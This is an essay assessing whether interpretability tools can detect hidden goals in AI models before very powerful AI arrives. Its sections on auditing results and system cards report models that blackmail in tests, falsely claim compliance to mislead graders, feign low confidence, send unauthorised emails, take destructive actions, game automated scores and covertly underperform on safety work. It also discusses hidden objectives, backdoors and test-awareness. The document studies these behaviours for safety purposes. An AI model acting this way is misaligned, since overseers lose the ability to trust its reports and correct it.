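Slow adoption would give interpretability researchers more time for some uses of AI. If hospitals and banks take until 2032 to hand important decisions to AI, a tool that matures in 2031 is early enough. But a laboratory uses its own models first. The three unreleased models that METR studied finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic's staff were using internal models in their research before the public knew about them. If one of those models had a hidden goal, it could influence the design or training data of its successor even if no outside customer ever used it. Interpretability tools would need to be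 able to detect such a goal before the company starts using the model internally.

Organisational bottlenecks can still slow progress inside a laboratory. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR found that the models were improving only about twice as fast. The polls are very loose evidence, but suppose they were right about the tasks staff had in mind. If AI makes some share of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, that share must be about 55% for the overall speed to double. Even if AI did that share instantly, the overall speed would rise only to about 2.2 times the original. Any large further acceleration would have to come from the other 45%, which might include waiting for training runs and deciding which experiments are worth doing.

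Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument about organisations also applies to AI laboratories, so it gives a reason to doubt that very powerful AI will arrive in 2027. It gives much less reason to think that anyone will have years to examine such AI before it matters.

### What would show the date to be met or missed

The clearest sign that very powerful AI had arrived in 2026 or 2027 would be a model that matched the standard of Epoch's staff on most of Epoch's tasks, including open-ended research, and did similarly well in other fields such as biology and engineering. Another sign would be if an outside evaluator found that AI, without human direction, was making the most important contributions to training new models. METR did not find this in October.

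Time horizons allow an earlier check. A system that works for weeks on its own should be able to complete tasks of at least 40 hours 80% of the time. In March 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at that rate. To reach 40 hours by the end of 2027, their horizon would have to double nearly five times, or about once every four and a half months, which would put it at about 16 hours by the middle of 2027. If it were still four or five hours by then, and companies' records of real work showed the same, 2027 would begin to look too early.

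Two things could make the forecasts hard to judge. The first very powerful AI will probably be used only inside the company that built it, so the public may learn of it months later, and only if the company lets an outside evaluator like METR test it and publish the results. And if governments or companies slow development substantially, very powerful AI might not arrive in 2027 even if the forecasters were right about what was possible.

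## How well interpretability finds hidden problems in current models

If very powerful AI arrives in 2027, much depends on whether interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by then, which is Anthropic's goal. In 2026, researchers used interpretability tools to learn things about Claude models that the models' answers had not revealed, including that one of them was apparently trying to mislead a grader. But researchers still have no good estimate of how many serious problems the tools miss. In one controlled test, an auditor with the best new tool found a planted motive only 12–15% of the time.

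### The auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and used it in an "auditing game". Amodei cited this exercise as evidence that interpretability was already useful.

The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the paper, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model's odd habits therefore had a single hidden cause, a tendency to do whatever it had been taught that reward models score highly.

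Four teams had three days to find a hidden problem in a model without being told what it was. The three teams that could use the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

This shows that access matters, but not how much interpretability added. The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried prompts that might expose the flaw. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which AI agents played the same game. The agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search for text that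 described the flaw. A company auditing a real model may have no such text to find, because a bad motive could develop from many small rewards that no document describes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the game again without the training data. They gave their auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a new tool called the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in English. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the hidden motive in 12–15% of its attempts with this tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read a description of the model's activations that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

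That is at least a fourfold improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed about six times out of seven. With a 13% chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report, but somebody would have to pick it out from about 17 wrong ones. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse an honest model.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint, and they applied the tool there. When they trained the tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. A real auditor would have to try many layers, at greater expense.

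When the agent could search only the data that contained the invented documents, it found them almost immediately and the new tool didn't help. Companies should therefore search their training data first. The tool is more useful when the data contains nothing that would reveal the problem.

### How activations become text

A sparse autoencoder leaves somebody to work out what each feature stands for, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes an activation directly. The obvious difficulty in training one is that nobody knows the correct description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get around this by having a second model rebuild the activation from the description alone:

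1. They make two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbalizer, which turns activations into text, and the other becomes the reconstructor, which turns text back into activations.
2. They give both copies a head start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
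3. They take a new activation h from the original model and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt as if it were a word. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 words and word fragments.
4. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing h, and produces its own version, ĥ.
5. They measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small distance, and the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

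The finished tools explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations (always guessing the average activation would explain none of it). Their description of the model therefore leaves out some of what the model represents.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

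The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the tool's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

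The tool's main fault is that it makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular source that the passage never mentioned. Researchers can catch such mistakes by checking the original text, but they have no such reference for statements about the model's intentions. False statements remained about as common throughout training, so more training may not reduce them. The tool was more accurate about general themes than details, and its statements were more likely to be true when they recurred at several nearby words. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

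A deceptive model might produce a deceptive verbalizer, since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model. The scoring gives some protection, because leaving out an important part of the activation should make the reconstruction worse. But the verbalizer could still miss things the model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. A model may be unable to name its backdoor even when other tools can detect it.

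The length of the tool's output also limits its use. Describing every word of a 10,000-word transcript would require about five million words of output, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

### Whether Claude recognises tests without mentioning it

The tool's most important use so far has been to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They chose 50 random points in the model's responses from each transcript and had the tool describe the activations there. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the transcript as test-aware. An AI grader made these judgements and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

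In 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic gives the rates for two of the evaluations, 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

The count of 10 depends on a rather low threshold. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as test-aware, both because the users were designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. And with 50 descriptions taken from each transcript, a tool that wrongly mentioned a test once in every 1,000 descriptions would make about 5% of transcripts count as test-aware. It is harder to attribute the 16% and 26% to such errors. But a description that names a benchmark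 may mean only that the model has seen similar problems before, not that it is behaving differently as a result.

Two further experiments support the tool. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal sense of being tested, the tool's measurements moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, test-awareness fell or stayed the same in every one. So the tool provides good evidence that one evaluation seems more artificial to Claude than another. It can't measure how often Claude believes it is being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that it does.

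The study also found a clear failure in the blackmail test, where the tool detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed. Part of the reason is that 50 random points can easily miss one sentence in a long response. But even right next to the words in which the model said it suspected a test, the tool's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion. This was the closest thing in the study to a case with a known answer.

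### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other main tool of 2026, the Jacobian lens, is simpler and takes much less compute to run. It shows which words a model's current activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the lens, starts with a tiny change to an activation halfway through the model. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the scores the model gives to every word in its vocabulary. A table of all such effects is called a Jacobian.

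On a single text, the table would mix the meaning of an activation with the accidents of the context. In a story about a bakery, thinking about the morning might make the model more likely to say "bread". The researchers therefore averaged the effects over 1,000 texts, which leaves mostly the connections that hold in general. This gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

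scores = W · norm(J · h)

where W is the model's own final step for turning activations into word scores, and norm is a standard rescaling. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

Early in the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later, before the model had written anything, it showed "leverage" and "threatening". Using the lens, researchers suppressed the model's recognition of the test, and blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13 of 180 (7%).

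The model stated this recognition in its written reasoning in 71% of the original runs, so anyone who read the reasoning would have known that the good behaviour might not be genuine. The lens made it possible to remove the recognition and see what difference it made.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, offers another possible explanation. Suppressing words such as "test" may simply stop the model from writing them, and what a model writes affects what it does next. But the model didn't blackmail anyone in the roughly 52 original runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be only about 2%. This calculation is rough because the runs came from just six prompts, but it suggests that the suppression did more than stop the model from writing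 certain words.

The lens has also helped researchers find explanations they might not have thought of. An auditing agent once gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up good news about interpretability instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to slip it instructions through outside text. The reviewer would not have guessed this from the transcript.

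The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the model from the auditing game even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". It showed neither word in a version of the model without the hidden motive. The logit lens, an older method that applies W directly to the activation, found neither word in the model with the motive.

The lens also misses a great deal. It can detect only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so a plan without a one-word name may not show up. Typically about 25 entries are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers also found that models can carry out routine tasks without using the part of their activity that the lens reads. The lens might therefore miss a bad habit that training had made automatic, and the researchers do not consider it sufficient for monitoring.

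Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. The reviewer's team reproduced many of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But *J-Lens*, which tried to replicate them on the much smaller and older GPT-2, found that the new lens performed worse than the logit lens at every layer of the smallest version. A commenter on the review tried using the lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based on counting words in the transcript, but this advantage was too small to pass the test the commenter had set beforehand. The reviewer seems right to conclude that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting what might be going on, but less useful for confirming it.

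### What interpretability has added to system cards

In 2026, the system cards that Anthropic publishes with each new model regularly included evidence from interpretability. The tools usually explained behaviour that people had already noticed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. A natural language autoencoder showed that the model represented the user as really being Russian well before it replied, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

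This is one of the best results so far because the problem arose naturally and the researchers confirmed the explanation independently. But users would have noticed the problem anyway.

The tools can also provide evidence that a model wasn't being deceptive. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator they had rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so it might have been deliberately hiding something. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and registered the conflict only as it answered. Circuit tracing supported the first part of this explanation.

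In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the faulty result came back. The word probably reflected the model's instructions, which stated that users could not see the tool's output, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence of a plan to deceive.

Claude Mythos Preview gave more worrying results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a case in which the model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to the line as a way of misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one. A careful reader could have seen that the declaration was false, but the autoencoder added evidence that it was not a careless mistake.

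In another case, the model accidentally came across the answers to a problem. It gave the correct answer but said it wasn't very confident, and a tool that translates activations into text suggested that it was trying not to look suspicious. This would have been hard to detect with behavioural tests, because a correct answer given with modest confidence looks innocent. Nobody can fully confirm this interpretation, but the model's behaviour fits it well.

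These cases are still a small part of what Anthropic learns about its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reproduces the 16 main findings of its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, which include sending unauthorised emails, falsifying the results of failed tools and becoming better at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Only one of the 16 mentions interpretability, as a reason to think that the model's awareness of being tested had not hidden important problems. Testers also found the main fault in a later model by watching its behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted.

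In the February report, Anthropic also said that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them alone. It compared this to the position of neuroscientists, who cannot yet rule out that a person is lying. By its own account, then, interpretability was one source of evidence among several.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal that would have modestly tested interpretability, according to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety roadmap. By 1 October the company would ensure that its alignment assessments used interpretability, and would aim for it to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also thoroughly test its arguments that its models were safe, probably by running its audits on deliberately misaligned models.

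Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the other parts of the goal, but only moderately confident about the interpretability parts, partly because applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the company had before release. This is a small-scale version of the race between interpretability and AI progress, since a tool that only works a month after a model's release can't help the company decide whether to release it.

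On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It had marked other goals in the archive as completed, but not this one. It gave the following account:

- Interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from it.
- It had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published the results, but "not as extensively as we had intended".
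- It had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution. This found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing it routinely.
- It wanted more time to think about which goals were most effective for alignment.

The Mythos Preview cases are good evidence that Anthropic learned something from interpretability tools that its behavioural tests had not shown. That is what the goal asked for, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of interpretability. Anthropic admitted that it fell short in testing the audits, which matters more for the 2027 goal. A company can use interpretability in every system card without knowing how often the tools miss a problem. Only tests on models with known flaws can measure that, and Anthropic did fewer of them than it had planned.

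The retirement also left the alignment part of the roadmap with no new target except a promise to keep the published constitution up to date. In the same roadmap, Anthropic still expected to be consistently running systematic alignment audits by the time its models could automate the work of top research teams, perhaps as soon as early 2027.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". On 1 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques to keep up, such as ones based on interpretability (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*).

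Hubinger's comment supports Amodei's view that interpretability is becoming more necessary, but it also suggests that interpretability is less likely to mature in time. He described a need for new techniques four months after Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, so he presumably didn't think the existing ones were enough.

### What it would take to show reliability

Researchers can measure whether a tool would "reliably detect most model problems" by estimating the fraction of flaws it misses, p. The chance that it catches the flaw in every one of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a miss, researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than about 3/n of such flaws.

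| Independent tests | Highest plausible miss rate with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

Five tests without a miss would be enough to support a claim that a method catches most flaws, if "most" means more than half. Thirty without a miss would support a claim that it catches 90%, which is a reasonable reading of "reliably". Preparing 30 flawed models would be a lot of work, but a company of Anthropic's size could do it. The 99.9% that Nanda has in mind for superintelligence would take about 3,000 tests, which seems out of reach.

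The tests must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. Forty prompts to one flawed model don't count as 40 tests, because they all concern the same flaw. The 20 attempts by an AI auditor imagined earlier wouldn't count as 20 tests either. Each test needs a different flaw, preferably planted by a different method, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Some models should have no planted flaw, since a tool that reports a flaw in every model would otherwise get a perfect score.

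Anthropic's published evidence falls well short of this. In its February risk report, Anthropic described three major exercises that tested its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models, and concluded that the methods caught "at least the large majority" of the concerning behaviours studied. If each exercise counted as one independent test and the auditors missed nothing, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. The exercises covered more than three behaviours, so they are somewhat stronger evidence than this calculation suggests. But they tested the whole auditing process, including behavioural tests, so a good result doesn't show that interpretability alone could have found the problems.

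### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The 3/n calculation also assumes that the flaws planted in tests are like the flaws that matter. There are good reasons to doubt this, and most suggest that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones.

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model heavily on a narrow subject. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens paper suspects that this keeps the subject active in the model all the time, which would explain why "reward" and "bias" came up during simple multiplication. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be active only when relevant.

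Planted flaws also tend to be ones that the model has been given a description of. The model in the auditing game had been trained on documents that described reward-model bias in plain English, so it had words for what it was doing. Both of Anthropic's new tools are designed to find things a model can put into words, and a model that had learned only from experience that certain answers score well might have no such description of its motive.

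Researchers first trained a second flawed model on invented documents about cheating at programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning in real training environments, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned in ways nobody had taught it. This is closer to how a natural flaw might develop. On ordinary coding requests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were essentially absent from a normal model. But many of these words already appeared after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning began. The lens may therefore have been detecting the content of the documents as much as the model's own tendencies.

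Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones, which nobody has trained the model to hide. In the February risk report, Anthropic said it had proved difficult to make models misaligned in a coherent or subtle way. The model in the auditing game readily revealed its motive until researchers gave it intensive extra training not to. If natural flaws are easier to find, that is reassuring about current models, but less so about future ones that are capable enough to hide flaws without being trained to.

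Very narrow flaws are hard to find with or without interpretability. Anthropic expects backdoors planted through poisoned training data to be especially difficult to catch, because the bad behaviour appears only in response to a particular trigger. An auditor who never produces the trigger may see nothing unusual in the model's answers or activations.

Better tests would use natural flaws whose causes researchers have since established, such as the bad translations that made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. A company could keep earlier versions of its models that had such flaws and ask auditors who don't know about the flaws to find out what was wrong. Few such cases exist, and they include only problems that somebody eventually noticed. If Anthropic resumes the testing it cut short, it could plausibly show by the end of 2027 that its tools catch most flaws of the kinds it knows how to plant.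 It is much less likely to have good evidence by then about flaws that a capable model has kept hidden from everyone.

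## Whether AI speeds up interpretability as much as it speeds up AI

When Amodei estimated that interpretability needed five to ten years to mature, he assumed that research would continue at its 2025 pace. AI now does much of the research at leading AI companies and has begun to help with interpretability, so the estimate may be too long. But AI's help with research also brings very powerful AI closer.

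### A simple model of the race

Suppose that, at the old pace, interpretability needs W more years of work and very powerful AI is C years away. AI speeds up interpretability by a factor a and progress towards very powerful AI by a factor b. Slowing down, or spending part of a lead over rivals, adds B calendar years. Interpretability is in time if

W/a ≤ C/b + B

Suppose, purely for illustration, that W = 5, C = 2 and B = 1. If AI progress stays at its old pace (b = 1), researchers have three years to do five years' work, so a must be at least 1.67. If AI progress doubles its pace (b = 2), they have two years to do the same work, so a must be at least 2.5.

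| Speed-up of AI progress (b) | Time until very powerful AI (C/b) | a needed with no extra time | a needed with one extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 years | 3.25 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 months | 7.5 | 3 |

METR's estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, with 1.3 and 3 both plausible, so the lower three rows are the relevant ones.

With no extra time, interpretability's speed-up (a) must be at least 2.5 times AI's (b), so speeding both up equally is never enough. With one extra year, speeding both up equally is enough if the speed-up is at least threefold. A year of delay is worth more when research is faster, because researchers working at three times the old pace do three years' work in that year. This is a good argument for combining AI help with a slowdown.

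In the model, a and b are averages over the whole period, but the most capable assistants arrive near the end of it, when little time remains to use them. W may also be much larger than five. If Nanda is right that current lines of research will not lead to highly reliable tools, speeding them up won't help much.

METR has measured something close to how much AI speeds up AI development, at least for one company. Nobody has published a comparable figure for interpretability, so the evidence there comes from individual projects.

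### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the most discussed of these projects, the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on 15 October 2026. He helped popularise the theory of superposition but now thinks he and most of the field misread the evidence for it.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a typical case of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata looked again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds asking what they had in common, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

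Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay at length. Cammarata tries to describe each neuron without listing nouns, and looks for a connection between the things it responds to before concluding that there isn't one. In one language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words too.

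Other neurons have several meanings that grew out of one another, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata applied this approach to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of them. Working with modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, the figure was about 90%, counting each neuron's two directions of activity separately. About 7% had two related meanings, and he did not yet understand 2–4%.

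The jump from 1.7% to 70% overstates the progress because, as Mowshowitz points out, the two percentages do not measure the same thing. With a random sample of 500, the margin of error on the 70% figure is only about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed two much stricter tests and applied them to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The first is whether the neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. The second is whether changing the neuron's activity affects how the model handles that concept. A neuron with one main meaning and a few related ones fails the first test because it also activates on other texts. The "iy" neuron, for example, fails if it responds to "do it yourself".

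Nanda makes a similar complaint. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked to him like mixtures.

His other objection is that even correct labels for single neurons could miss what neurons do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most of those pairs presumably do nothing interesting, but a list of single neurons doesn't show which pairs matter.

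Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron that researchers identify limits what its neighbours could be doing. He therefore thinks that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching an unmapped one for something as vague as "deception". If he is right, interpretability will speed up as the map fills in. But he calls his most optimistic conclusion, that this might be most of what researchers need, "highly speculative".

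Whether the approach scales is also uncertain. Cammarata reported similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but had not yet published the technical paper with the details. Sampling neurons from a huge model is much easier than mapping it. The 500 neurons he judged in GPT-2 XL are one in 614 of its neurons, and the most advanced models have millions of neurons. The newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests that AI agents could do much of this work, which seems plausible because it consists of a very large number of small, similar tasks.

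Some independent evidence supports studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ordinary neurons describe its computation as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. If this holds for the largest models, researchers could skip the expense of training an autoencoder and keep the information it would lose.

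Cammarata's result is weaker evidence that AI speeds up interpretability than it first appears. AI tools helped him examine many neurons, but he reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron by looking at old pictures for a few seconds. If he is right, he mainly showed that the job is smaller than people thought. That is just as useful in the formula, where halving W has the same effect as doubling a. But there may not be another insight like this, while AI assistants will probably get better.

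### Labels that AI writes

AI has taken over labelling more completely than any other part of interpretability. When an autoencoder produces millions of features, nobody can read examples of each one, so researchers have AI models write the labels.

AI-written labels on the website Neuronpedia don't always agree. For one neuron in the small version of GPT-2, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that it responds to words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 wrote that it responds to mentions of a specific basketball player and to patterns of repeated numerals. The site shows no score for either label, so a reader can't tell which is better. For one autoencoder feature, however, Neuronpedia lists "phrases related to cleanliness and orderliness" from one model and nearly the same description from another. These are only two examples, and agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since two models may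 make the same mistake.

AI can therefore make labelling almost instant without making interpretability much faster, because someone still has to check which labels are true. If AI did part of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, that part would have to be 60% of the total for a to reach 2.5. If checking results and deciding what to study next take more than 40% of researchers' time, a can't reach 2.5 unless AI speeds those up too.

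### Automated alignment research

In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, AI agents did more of the research themselves. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that the agents scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers reached 23% in a week.

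The August experiment covered more problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to reduce in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. It searched the literature and proposed a training method.
2. Another agent checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
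3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
4. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to choose its next attempt.

A run could last up to 48 hours. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. These methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

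For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same faults. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage because they could try a method, see the score and improve it, while the researchers could not change their proposals after submitting them. The result shows how well AI can do with many attempts, which doesn't mean its ideas are better than the researchers'.

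In another test, closer to real work, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 solutions on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best solution closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit covering the ten faults, while Anthropic's full process, which produced the commercial version, closed 72%. That is impressive for 60 hours of work, though the full process also has to deal with problems that the audit doesn't measure.

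The agents also cost only about $4 an hour, according to Clubic, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At that price, running a thousand agents day and night for a year would cost about $35 million. Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people worked full time on interpretability in 2025. If agents could do the same work, the field's small size would soon stop mattering.

But none of this was interpretability research. The agents reduced bad behaviour and could check their success against a reliable score. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. A lie detector for advanced AI has to solve a problem of that kind.

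Reducing measured deception may make interpretability more necessary, because a model can also improve its score by learning to deceive in ways the tests miss. The unseen test and the audit make that less likely, but both still judge the model by its behaviour. If agents can produce dozens of apparent fixes in a weekend, developers will need a good way to tell which ones actually reduce deception.

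### Which parts of the work AI can speed up

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, 2026) gives a reason to expect AI to speed up some interpretability work about as much as it speeds up AI development, and the rest much less. It argues that running alignment experiments takes much the same skills as running experiments to make AI more capable. Companies are already building AI that can run capability experiments, so AI that can run alignment experiments will come with it. Conceptual work, which includes deciding what to measure, is harder to automate because nothing reliably shows whether it is making progress.

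Interpretability needs both experiments and conceptual work. Training probes, tracing circuits and running audits on flawed models are experiments, and AI can probably speed them up about as much as it speeds up other AI research. Deciding whether an explanation is good enough, or whether a planted flaw resembles a natural one, is mostly conceptual. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders on measures that turned out to be weak evidence of their usefulness, and many AI agents working on the same measures would have made the same mistake faster.

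Capabilities research has conceptual problems too, but it also has benchmarks, pretraining loss and paying customers to show when something works. AI will therefore probably speed up interpretability less than capabilities research unless companies deliberately give interpretability more than its share of AI labour. They could do so, and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small step in that direction.

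Agents also still struggle with open-ended research. Clubic describes an August 2026 study, co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in which agents gave up promising ideas too early and ignored outside feedback. The study assessed only two agent-written papers, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Epoch AI found when it gave models its own research tasks. Agents will probably get better at open-ended research. For the timing argument to hold, though, they have to do so before very powerful AI arrives, and the same improvement would help bring about that AI.

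### Whether the assistant can be trusted

Using AI to build interpretability tools also raises a problem that is less serious in ordinary AI research. The tools are meant to reveal whether a model is deceptive, but the model helping to build them may itself be deceptive. It could undermine the work in small ways, such as giving a suspicious neuron a harmless label or reporting that a promising experiment had failed. AI-written labels already vary so much that one false label would be hard to notice.

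Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks people don't have to align superhuman AI themselves, only do the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do that research. Such a model would help greatly, but developers need a reason to trust it. If they are waiting for interpretability before they trust the model, they can't also rely on the model to finish interpretability.

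Current models give some grounds for concern. A later check of the August experiment found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents, for example, reran the same method until it got a better score by chance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some tasks when they were framed as safety research, without saying so. Such underperformance is especially damaging here because it lowers a but not b.

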